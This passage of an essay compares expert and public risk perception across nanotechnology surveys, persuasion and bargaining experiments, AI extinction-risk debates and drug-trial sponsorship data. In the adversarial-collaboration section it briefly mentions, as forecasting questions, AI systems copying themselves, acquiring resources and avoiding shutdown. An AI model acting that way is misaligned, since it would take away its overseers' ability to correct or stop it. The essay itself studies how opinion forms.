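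The samples were also very different. The 46 Swiss experts were people the researchers could easily reach, at a conference or in a nanotechnology laboratory, so they may not be typical of the field. Scheufele and colleagues contacted about 1,000 leading authors and received replies from more than a third. But such a list leaves out most people in industry, and only 6 percent of those who replied worked there.

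The American result counts against both the claim about ignorance and the reply about self-interest. The gap on health is too large to attribute to chance. The gap on pollution is less certain, because two groups of this size with identical opinions would differ by five points in about one of every 30 surveys. Scheufele said in the university's announcement that the scientists were admitting that nobody had done the research, not reporting problems. His interpretation is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it. It asked scientists whether they agreed that these harms might happen, and a scientist who had seen alarming results could give the same answer as one who had seen none.

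Experts and the public differed most over jobs, a subject on which technical expertise in nanotechnology is little help. As in the Pew surveys on AI, each group may have been right about its own prospects. Only the item on self-replicating robots relates to molecular manufacturing. The other questions are about materials and devices, and the surveys barely address the catastrophes that Joy had in mind.

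### The Australian survey

Capon, Gillespie and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, found that the public worried more than scientists about health risks, so the type of risk does not fully explain which group is more worried. In 2013 they telephoned 1,355 members of the Australian public, along with 301 academics, 19 government staff and 21 business people involved in nanotechnology. They asked whether manufactured nanomaterials were a risk to the respondent's health, and whether putting them in various products was a risk.

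| Share who saw a risk | Public | Academics | Government | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To their own health | 66% | 27% | 21% | 5% |
| In food | 85% | 55% | 33% | 20% |
| In cosmetics and sunscreens | 72% | 40% | 44% | 11% |
| In medicines | 71% | 33% | 16% | 5% |
| In pesticides | 64% | 39% | 35% | 24% |
| In tennis racquets and computers | 40% | 7% | 11% | 0% |

The scientists' answers on health are almost the same in both surveys, at 27 percent in Australia and about 30 percent in the United States. The public's answers differ much more, at 66 percent in Australia and 20 percent in the United States. Whether experts appear more or less worried than the public in these surveys therefore depends mostly on the public's answers.

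The public's figure of 66 percent is a poor measure of settled fear, because several things could have raised it. The Australian interviewers began by telling people that over 1,000 products on the market contained manufactured nanomaterials, including some food containers, cosmetics and sunscreens. A public argument about nanoparticles in sunscreen was also just starting. Thirty percent of the public had never heard of nanotechnology, and people with no opinion may simply agree with a statement an interviewer reads to them. Capon and colleagues also left out everyone who said "don't know".

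People who were more familiar with nanotechnology worried less, as Brooks would expect. Among those who had not heard of it, 81 percent saw a risk to their health, compared with 64 percent of those with some familiarity and 54 percent of those who had both talked about it and looked up information. If the whole public had been as worried as this last group, the gap with academics would have been 27 points instead of 39. This comparison may understate the effect of knowledge, because people who have looked something up know much less than people who research it. It may also overstate the effect, because enthusiasts are more likely to look things up. An experiment such as the one Dan Kahan and colleagues ran on nanotechnology is a better way to learn how information affects opinion.

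Trust was about as strongly related to worry as familiarity was. After allowing for familiarity, age and sex, people with high trust in scientists had roughly a quarter of the odds of seeing a health risk compared with people with low trust. However, Capon and colleagues asked how much people trusted scientists to keep them safe from any health effects of nanomaterials, so answering "a lot" is nearly the same as saying that the danger to oneself is small.

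The figures for government and business come from very few people. Four government respondents and one business respondent saw a risk to their health. The true share of government staff who see such a risk could easily be anywhere between 6 and 46 percent, so they could be much less or much more worried than academics.

The business result is interesting despite the small sample because it compares people who work on the same technology for different employers. Business respondents were less worried than academics on all six questions. If they had shared the academics' views, only about one survey in 60 would have found no more than one person in a group of 20 worried about their health. A financial stake could explain this result, but so could knowledge or selection, and a sample of 20 is too small to determine which.

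### Developers, toxicologists and regulators

These surveys all treat nanotechnology experts as one group. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) divided them by the work they do. In 2010, the researchers invited 2,100 experts in the United States and Canada to answer an online survey, and 404 did.

For the developers, the researchers excluded papers that mentioned terms such as toxicity, safety or pollution, then drew 1,200 names at random from more than 5,700 authors with at least five well-cited papers on nanotechnology. For the health and safety scientists, they drew 500 names from the authors listed in a database of research on the harms of nanomaterials. No such list existed for regulators, so they found 400 through conference attendance lists, referrals and the websites of agencies such as the US Environmental Protection Agency and Health Canada.

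Developers are often called upstream scientists because their work comes at the start of a material's life. Downstream scientists study or regulate the material's effects on health and the environment.

| | Developers | Health and safety scientists | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 180 | 121 | 103 |
| Response rate | 16% | 33% | 32% |
| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
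| Benefits greatly or somewhat outweigh risks | 81% | 66% | 58% |
| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Work at a university | 82% | 89% | 0% |
| Men | 89% | 60% | 65% |

The gap in optimism shown in the table remains almost as large when "don't know" answers are excluded. Among people who gave an opinion, about 69 percent of developers and 36 percent of regulators thought the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

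The pattern of doubt only partly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough. He expected people who produce knowledge to be less certain than those who use it, but the developers were the most willing to give a verdict. His theory can explain this if the relevant knowledge is about harm, because toxicologists produce that knowledge and developers are not closely involved in producing it. But then regulators, who use the toxicologists' results, should also have been confident, and they were the least confident group.

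Beaudrie and colleagues also asked how risky 14 situations were, such as workers handling nanomaterials or factories releasing them into water. Developers gave the lowest average rating in every case and regulators the highest, though the groups largely agreed on which situations were riskier. The gap was widest for risks to workers.

When Beaudrie and colleagues combined the 14 ratings into one score, developers saw modestly less risk than health and safety scientists and regulators, who did not differ reliably from each other. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen health and safety scientist would see more risk than a randomly chosen developer about 58 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen regulator would do so about 65 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

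They then looked for attitudes that predicted a person's score. The coefficients below show how many standard deviations perceived risk rises when an attitude rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the analysis stays the same.

| Attitude | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Seeing more risk in ten other technologies, such as nuclear power and vaccines | 0.41 |
| Believing that the risks of nanomaterials are new and uncertain | 0.21 |
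| Preferring precautionary regulation | 0.19 |
| Confidence in markets and voluntary rules | −0.10 |

Once the analysis included these attitudes, an expert's group no longer mattered. Beaudrie and colleagues concluded that attitudes, not group membership as such, drive the differences. This is too strong, because an expert's work may have produced the attitudes. Suppose that training in toxicology convinces people that nanomaterials pose new risks, and that this belief makes them worry. An analysis that holds the belief constant will then find that training has no effect, even though training caused the worry. Believing that a material has new and uncertain risks is also similar to believing that it is risky.

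Allowing for sex, education and the year of a person's degree reduced the difference between developers and health and safety scientists by about two-fifths, even before attitudes were considered. Women tended to see more risk, and few developers were women. Recent graduates saw slightly more risk than older colleagues, perhaps because experience reassures people or because the younger scientists trained when the toxicology of nanomaterials was already a field of study.

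The survey's most useful result, which Beaudrie and colleagues mention only briefly, is that the three groups did not differ reliably in how much risk they saw in the ten other technologies. If the gap over nanotechnology arose because anxious people became toxicologists and cheerful people became engineers, the toxicologists should also have been more worried about nuclear power, pesticides and genetically modified crops. The developers were calmer only about their own technology, so temperament is a poor explanation. Something specific to nanotechnology has to account for the gap, and the obvious candidates are what people know about it and what they gain from it.

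### How the two kinds of scientist reason

Around 2005, Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison interviewed about 20 scientists about the risks of nanotechnology. None of the upstream scientists, who were mostly physicists and chemists, was particularly worried. They thought nanotechnology had been going on for years and could not see why people were singling it out. Most of the downstream scientists thought that nanomaterials might pose new and unforeseen risks.

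According to Mody, nearly all the upstream scientists had learned about the toxicity of nanomaterials from outlets such as the *New York Times* and CNN. Only one had read peer-reviewed articles on it. Though they had no special knowledge of the subject, some made Brooks's claim about it, and were adamant that the concerns had no scientific merit and came from "fearful activists and/or ill-informed Luddites". Mody calls this a double standard, because the scientists thought the public irrational for relying on the same kinds of sources as they did.

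Powell's sample was small, but Johansson and Boholm found much the same contrast using a different method. Johansson, an anthropologist, spent a year among nanoscientists in Gothenburg in 2003 and 2004, and later a year at two campuses of the University of California. He interviewed 74 upstream scientists and 29 toxicologists, and watched them work.

In the laboratory he could hardly tell the two groups apart. Both followed the same safety protocols, designed for larger particles, and both saw following them as part of doing good science. How strictly people followed the rules depended on how many others shared the room, and scientists with a laboratory to themselves often worked without protective gear. One toxicologist, who had to wear gloves to handle samples and take them off to type, wore only one glove without considering the extra exposure.

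The difference appeared in conversation, where upstream scientists spoke of their materials with affection. One called nanotubes "sexy" and thought scientists should give them "a little freedom", and another compared nanomaterials to babies that need educating. When asked about danger, one replied that sunbathing and drinking can kill you too. During the Swedish fieldwork, scientists there were making carbon nanotubes without protective clothing, although a speaker at a 2004 conference had pointed out that the tubes resemble asbestos.

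The toxicologists had seen nanoparticles kill cells. One of them used an electron microscope to show Johansson that a common type of clay contained needles about 80 nanometres wide, and said that this was why they now used a mask and a fume box. The toxicologist was responding to evidence, and the precautions were inconvenient, so the worry was probably sincere. But needles that look dangerous may not be harmful, and a frightening picture can persuade toxicologists too.

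Some of the contrast could be due to time or place. All the toxicologists were in California, and about half of the people Johansson interviewed were Swedish engineers he had spoken to some five years earlier, when there was less research on toxicity. Powell's interviews make this explanation less likely, since she found a similar divide within one university.

### Do downstream scientists know more, or need the danger to be real?

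Downstream scientists may worry more because they know more about harm, or because their work depends on people taking harm seriously, just as a developer's work depends on people wanting the material. In the survey by Beaudrie and colleagues, 82 percent of the developers and 89 percent of the health and safety scientists worked at universities, so company pay can't explain much of the gap between them, but grants and reputation might. A finding that nanotubes are harmless would help a chemist who makes them and might end a toxicologist's project.

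Powell's interviews support the knowledge explanation, because the calm scientists had not read the research that worried the others. *Great deeds or great risks?* (Bertoldo, Mays and colleagues, 2016) also supports it, and comes closest to separating the effect of experts' knowledge from that of their jobs. The study compared experts by scientific background and by professional role in nanotechnology. If experts mostly say what their jobs require, role should have affected whether they saw nanotechnology as a risk. It did not, but background did. Physicists and chemists saw mainly opportunities, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists saw both opportunities and risks.

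There are two reasons for caution. First, Bertoldo and colleagues found their respondents through European research networks on the safety of nanomaterials and a workshop on regulating them. Even the physicists were probably involved in safety work, so the respondents' roles may have been too similar for an effect to show. Second, the social scientists saw risks, although few of them can have known much toxicology. They may share toxicologists' habit of asking how a technology affects people without sharing their knowledge of, for example, how nanotubes affect the lungs.

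The regulators' answers also count against the idea that knowledge of harm produced the worry. Regulators spent about a third of their time on nanotechnology, compared with more than half for the health and safety scientists, and fewer than half of the regulators had a doctorate. If knowledge explained the worry, they should have been less worried than the health and safety scientists. Instead they were at least as worried, and they were significantly more likely to believe that the risks were new and to want precaution. Regulators have a stake in being cautious, because the public will blame the agency if a product it allowed turns out to be dangerous, but will rarely notice a useful product that it delayed. Johansson and Boholm describe another paper by the same team in which regulators had much less confidence than the other experts that agencies were ready to manage the risks. Regulators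 may have inside knowledge of this, but they may also benefit from saying it, because it supports the case for a larger budget.

The best evidence that developers' interests affect their judgement is their answers about novelty. On a four-point scale, their average agreement was 3.5 with the statement that nanomaterials promise benefits that larger forms of the same materials cannot provide, but only 2.9 with the matching statement about risks. Health and safety scientists gave nearly equal answers to the two. As materials get smaller, a greater share of their atoms is on the surface, which makes them more reactive. This can make a catalyst better or a particle more toxic, so physics gives no obvious reason to expect new benefits without new risks. However, seeing more novelty in the benefits than in the risks is convenient for a field that seeks funding and faces questions about safety,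 and whose supporters in government had promised "the next industrial revolution".

A developer who had seen the benefits firsthand and never read any toxicology might honestly give the same answers. But people who know they have not read the research should often say "don't know", and developers said it least, so ignorance alone does not explain their confidence. Wanting the material to be safe would help explain it, as would ordinary overconfidence.

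Toxicologists who need grants also have a convenient position to take. They gain most from saying that the risks are uncertain and need more study, rather than from raising alarm. This is close to what the toxicologists told Johansson, but it was also true, since nobody had tested most of the materials and results for one size or shape of particle did not carry over to others. People trying to spread fear would have welcomed the question "Are nanomaterials dangerous?", but the toxicologists disliked it because some nanomaterials are dangerous, some are not and a few even help cells to grow.

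Regulation can slow developers' work, so their opinions on it may show whether they are protecting their own interests. Elizabeth Corley, who ran the American survey with Scheufele, later used its data to study which nanoscientists supported regulation. Those who saw more risk supported it more, but those who saw more benefit did not generally support it less. Economic conservatives supported it less, so the scientists' advice was affected by their politics as well as by their science. In the survey by Beaudrie and colleagues, even the developers thought existing rules were inadequate and leaned towards precaution, which counts against the idea that they were simply protecting their field. But self-interest may have played some part, because Corley's scientists, nearly all of whom worked outside industry, were slightly more in favour of regulating commercial research than academic research.

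These surveys are old, and most research on the toxicity of nanomaterials came after them. Even the French interviews with scientists, environmentalists and lay people published in 2023 took place between 2012 and 2014. Developers today may know much more about toxicity than those Powell met. A new survey that tested developers' knowledge of toxicity would show whether those who know more are also more worried.

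The two explanations, knowledge and interest, may also be hard to separate, because people's interests affect what they bother to learn. A chemist gains little by reading toxicology, and Johansson and Boholm cite research showing that nanoengineering students encounter it as a separate field that is someone else's job. Companies may behave similarly. Technology Law Source's *New European Public Perception Survey* (2007) reports that 65 percent of the companies in a second survey by Siegrist's team did no risk assessment of their nanoparticles. Mody reports that in another survey, of 82 laboratories and manufacturers worldwide, 43 percent believed their nanomaterials posed no special risks, and those that did see special risks were more likely to monitor the workplace. A firm that believes its particles are harmless has little reason to measure them, and without measurements it can keep believing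 this in good faith.

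## Experiments that change what people know or what they stand to gain

People choose much of what they learn, so survey links between knowledge and worry are hard to interpret. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding what people read or which side of a dispute they will profit from.

### Balanced information about nanotechnology

In December 2006 Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, who studies how values affect beliefs about risk, and four colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,862 American adults. Everyone read a brief definition of nanotechnology. About 350 also read two short paragraphs, one on benefits such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and one on risks such as particles that may harm people who breathe them in. Everyone then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, from 1 (risks would greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits would greatly outweigh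 risks).

The team published the results in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009). *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) gives the figures in more detail. The average was almost the same among people who had not read the paragraphs (2.66) and people who had (2.65). But the information moved people with different values in different directions. The team had used 30 questions to measure whether each person leaned towards individualism or communitarianism (roughly, whether people should look after themselves or one another) and towards hierarchy or equality.

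| Outlook | Average without information | Average with information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualist | 2.62 | 2.73 | +0.11 |
| Communitarian | 2.70 | 2.54 | −0.16 |
| Hierarchical | 2.64 | 2.72 | +0.08 |
| Egalitarian | 2.67 | 2.58 | −0.09 |
| Individualist and hierarchical | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Communitarian and egalitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Kahan argues that individualists resist claims of danger because such claims justify restrictions on business, while egalitarians already blame business for inequality and readily believe that it also endangers health.

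Braman and colleagues overstated the evidence when they wrote that their results "strongly confirmed" this theory. The gap between individualists and communitarians shifted by only 0.27 of a point on a scale spanning three points. They also used a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction, which makes the usual 5 percent standard easier to meet. Even so, the split between hierarchical and egalitarian people met only a looser 10 percent standard.

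The lack of any average effect matters more for Brooks's claim. People who had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology averaged 2.51 whether or not they read the paragraphs, while those who already knew something about it averaged 3.23 without reading them. If ignorance explained this gap, some information should have moved the first group's average toward the second's. By a rough calculation, an effect that closed a quarter of the gap would probably have been detectable in groups of this size.

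However, the text may have left the average unchanged because it gave reasons on both sides. It was also only two paragraphs long, about 140 words, which is too short to give readers an engineer's experience.

### Who learns about a technology in the first place

The same survey gives better evidence about why informed people are calm. Among people who had not read the paragraphs, 81 percent of those familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. Pollsters had taken such differences as a sign that the public would view nanotechnology more favourably as it learned more.

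Kahan's team found that people familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about gay marriage, pornography, the internet, privately owned guns, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology can't explain why they worried less about such unrelated things, so they must have differed from the rest of the public in some other way. Among experts, by contrast, Beaudrie and colleagues found that developers of nanomaterials were calmer than toxicologists about nanomaterials but not about other technologies. A generally relaxed attitude to risk may therefore explain much of the calm of informed members of the public, but not that of developers.

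Kahan's own explanation, quoted in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), is that technology enthusiasts tend to learn about new technologies before other people. In the Cultural Cognition Project's summary, *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, his team accuses commentators who draw the pollsters' conclusion of confusing cause and effect.

His team's figures support the criticism of the pollsters better than the explanation. In Braman and colleagues' statistical model, a white communitarian had a 15 percent chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 18 percent for a white individualist. A bachelor's degree raised the individualist's chance to 29 percent, and a white male individualist with a PhD had a 63 percent chance. Education and sex evidently mattered much more than outlook. The team also asked about values and familiarity in a single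 survey, so it did not observe enthusiasts becoming informed.

Kahan's group later tested whether people believe experts because of what the experts know, in an experiment described in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski 2009). People read arguments about nanotechnology from fictional policy experts and tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. People with different outlooks moved closer together in their opinions when they saw experts with values like theirs on both sides. So if all the practitioners who offer reassurance seem to admire business, people who distrust business may discount their reassurance, however much they know. The experts were invented, though, and most of the public had no prior opinion of nanotechnology worth defending.

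Lay people who learned about nanotechnology more gradually did not move toward the experts' views either. *Risk Perceptions Starting to Shift?* (2010) compares a panel of 76 US citizens with 177 nanotechnology experts. The two groups began with similar views of risks and benefits, but by the first follow-up the citizens' views had begun to diverge from the experts', particularly on risks to society. The study had no comparison panel of citizens who were not following the subject, so it is impossible to tell whether learning caused the divergence.

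### Giving AI experts something to read

Field suspects that AI experts doubt the danger because they don't know the safety literature. He included a small experiment relevant to this in his survey.

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and then rated the same statements again. Each text took less than five minutes to read. One was an essay by Stuart Russell on the danger of machines with badly chosen goals. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a dramatic forecast of rapid AI progress. The third was from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies. The last, a *Wired* article on preventing malicious uses of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a baseline.

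Of the 111 experts, 87 continued past the reading. They were slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the type of text made little difference. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing.

Field took this as evidence that experts hold stable worldviews that are hard to shift, but his sample was too small to show that. If about 22 people read each text, he could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which would be a remarkable effect for five minutes of reading. He would have missed a modest but useful effect. The 24 people who stopped may also have been the ones the texts irritated most.

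Even so, the result counts against Field's own suggestion that unfamiliarity explains the doubt. Some of the experts' comments also suggest other reasons for disagreement. One reader complained that the text extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and another that it offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Both objected to the text's way of reasoning about the future, not to unfamiliar concepts such as instrumental convergence, and someone who rejects that reasoning may reject it just as firmly after reading more papers.

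### A talk at Harvard

A larger change followed a longer, more personal argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and answered audience questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people before and after the event to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

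About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
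| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The study had no control group, so we don't know how many people would have changed their answers after an hour-long talk on another subject. This limits what otherwise looks like evidence that learning about the danger makes people worry, contrary to the deficit model. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their mean estimate beforehand was already about three times that of the AI researchers in Grace's 2023 survey. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after listening to Soares, even though their answers were anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study and has a stake in showing that his arguments persuade people.

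The people who already knew the subject well are more informative than the newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between how much people had heard and the estimates they gave on arrival. If an evening of argument adds 12 points and the effect lasts, people who had heard a great deal should have arrived with higher estimates than people who had heard a little. Perhaps the effect fades, or perhaps those who keep reading find good counterarguments. Newcomers may also attend such a talk only if they are already alarmed, while people who know the subject come for other reasons. Whichever is right, newcomers' reactions on the night are a poor guide to what they would believe after a year of study.

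### Eight weeks of structured debate

The Forecasting Research Institute gave both sides much more time. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the institute had found that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, thought extinction from AI much less likely than AI specialists did. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments. The institute therefore brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 concerned about it, and asked them to find out why they disagreed.

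*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on a project that brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, made forecasts, debated online and held paired video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

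| Median forecast | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, asked at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
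| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The debate did not cause all of even this small movement. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

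The sceptics had read long essays arguing that AI is dangerous, questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, and could describe the other side's arguments well. At least in this small group, lack of exposure to the arguments does not explain why they remained sceptical. Krueger and Field expected practitioners to worry more if they knew the arguments, and this is a much more demanding test of that idea than a five-minute text. But most of the sceptics were forecasters, not AI engineers. The organisers had also picked them partly because they gave extinction a probability below 1 percent, and people chosen for holding a view firmly may be unusually hard to persuade.

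Brooks's theory that alarm comes from overestimating machines does no better. In this debate the specialists were the alarmed ones, and the two groups almost agreed on whether very capable AI would exist by 2100. Dividing each group's final estimate of catastrophe by its estimate that such AI will arrive gives a rough idea of the danger each saw once it had arrived:

Sceptical group: 0.12 / 90 ≈ 0.13 percent

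Concerned group: 20 / 88 ≈ 23 percent

The second figure is about 170 times the first. Nearly all of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, and knowing how to build AI does little to settle that. Some of the gap also reflects a strict definition of existential catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which people lived on under the control of machines would not qualify.

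Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed mainly about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability in every field, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human being, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different ways of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

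The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics wanted to see demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI safe, so evidence that persuaded one side would often not persuade the other.

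Both groups considered whether their own peers would change their minds to be one of the most informative future events. This could reflect a reasonable use of other people's knowledge, or loyalty to the group. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, argued that the two groups had unequal reasons to resist persuasion: AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1 percent to 2 percent. This is a fair point, although superforecasters may also dislike looking credulous to other forecasters.

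Scholars who study less dramatic subjects are sometimes more willing to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey and interviews of 29 scholars from 13 projects in which academic opponents worked on a joint study. About 34 percent said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent said it was complicated. These scholars had all completed their projects, so the survey missed any that ended in a quarrel. They could also test their theories with new experiments, which nobody can do for human extinction.

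### Assigning people a side

Researchers can test the effect of stakes by randomly assigning people to sides in a dispute. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied why people fail to reach settlements that would save both sides money. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992, *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*) had already found that negotiators in a simulated dispute, in which a strike cost both parties money, judged fairness in a way that favoured their own side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews later experiments based on a real lawsuit from Texas.

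In that case, a motorcyclist injured in a collision with a car had sued the driver for $100,000. The researchers put students into pairs and randomly made one the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Each then privately predicted how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same material, and earned a small bonus if the prediction was within $5,000. They also wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a sum, while legal costs mounted for both. If they failed, the judge's award decided the outcome. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

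Students playing the motorcyclist predicted higher awards than students playing the driver, although both groups had read the same pages and would be paid for accuracy. The further apart a pair's predictions were, the less likely the pair was to settle.

That link alone doesn't show that bias prevented agreement, since stubborn people might both make extreme predictions and refuse to compromise. So in an experiment published in 1995, the researchers told some students which side they were on before they read the case, as usual, and told others only afterwards.

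| When students learned their side | Gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the case | about $18,600 | 28% |
| After reading the case | about $6,900 | 6% |

The two groups had the same information and the same amount of money at stake when they negotiated. They differed only in whether they had a side while they were reading. The result suggests that much of the bias from having a stake arises as people take in evidence, because the points in their favour seem more important. People who read the case neutrally and then gain a stake have less opportunity to weigh the evidence in this way.

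The students probably believed what they wrote. Their predictions were private, so they could not use them to bluff an opponent, and a dishonest prediction would have reduced their chance of a bonus.

The researchers also tried to reduce the bias. Telling students about it did little good, because they assumed that it affected the other side. In the experiment described in *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997), asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent. If the same is true of AI, accusing practitioners of self-interest is unlikely to change their minds, but asking them to write down the best evidence against their own view might. The participants in the institute's debate on AI did a related exercise by summarising each other's arguments, but people can describe an opponent's case well and still see no weakness in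 their own.

This kind of bias can arise without money at stake. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied it at international debating competitions, where organisers announce a motion and assign each team a side shortly before the debate. The researchers questioned debaters who had prepared their side but not yet spoken. Debaters had moved towards the position they had to defend. Compared with debaters assigned the opposite side, they were more likely to believe facts that supported their own, gave more to charities associated with it and thought it the stronger side.

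When organisers assign debaters a side, the debaters gain nothing from sincerely believing in it, except that belief may make them more persuasive. Company chief executives and heads of campaign groups, who argue for one position every week, have the same motive to believe what they say.

### From students to scientists

The experiments don't establish that a career biases a scientist more than a few dollars can bias a student in half an hour. A scientist's situation differs from a student's in ways that could make the bias weaker or stronger.

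Training in argument doesn't seem to offer much protection. Some of the students in the lawsuit experiments were studying law, and competitive debaters practise defending positions they don't hold. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. When asked which other districts were comparable with their own, union leaders named districts that paid slightly more on average than those the boards named. Strikes were more likely where the two lists differed more. The negotiators were experienced and had a great deal at stake, but they had not been randomly assigned to their sides.

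Scientific training may help more, because experiments correct mistakes. If an engineer is too optimistic about a new way to train a model, the model performs badly and the engineer finds out within days. But experiments mainly correct knowledge of how to build systems. An engineer who is too optimistic about what machines will do in 2060 gets no such correction, and neither does a safety researcher who is too pessimistic.

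Bias also has more room when the evidence is ambiguous. The lawsuit suited the experiment because it contained good points for both sides. A chemist with a stake in nanotubes would struggle to explain away clear damage in the lungs of exposed animals, but could easily doubt whether workers will ever breathe in a comparable dose. Almost everything about the danger from future AI is open to interpretation, so a stake should distort opinions about it more than opinions about the toxicity of a particular material.

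On the other hand, the experiments gave people an opponent, which most researchers don't have when they estimate the probability of extinction. This could be why the AI researchers in Grace's survey gave the same median estimate whether they worked at companies or universities. If a company salary affected judgement as strongly as being assigned the role of the driver did, the two groups' estimates should have differed, unless academics had nearly as much at stake. The experiments are probably a better guide to executives and campaigners, who have opponents and an audience to persuade, than to the researchers who fill in most surveys.

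The result about timing is the most useful one for scientists, because most of them learn about the risks of their work after choosing it, like the students who knew their side before they read the case. The physicists and chemists whom Maria Powell interviewed had been making small particles for years before they read about toxicity in the newspapers. Many AI safety researchers encountered the arguments that AI could cause extinction before their jobs depended on them, but they too have a side when they read each new study.

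A university could test whether having a side affects how scientists read evidence of danger. It could teach a randomly chosen half of its new doctoral students about the risks of AI or nanomaterials before they choose a supervisor, and teach the other half the same course a year later. If having a side matters, the students who took the course early should end up more responsive to the evidence, whichever way it points.

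## Records of funding and employment

Drug companies have had a stake in the results of drug trials for decades, far longer than the half hour that students have one in an experiment. Medical journals ask authors to state who paid for a trial, so researchers can sort thousands of trials by sponsor and compare the results. These trials are the best available record of how expert conclusions vary with real stakes.

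### Drug and device trials

Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) wrote *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer with studies that had other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Each risk ratio below is the share of manufacturer-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

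| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Adequate blinding (hiding who received the treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

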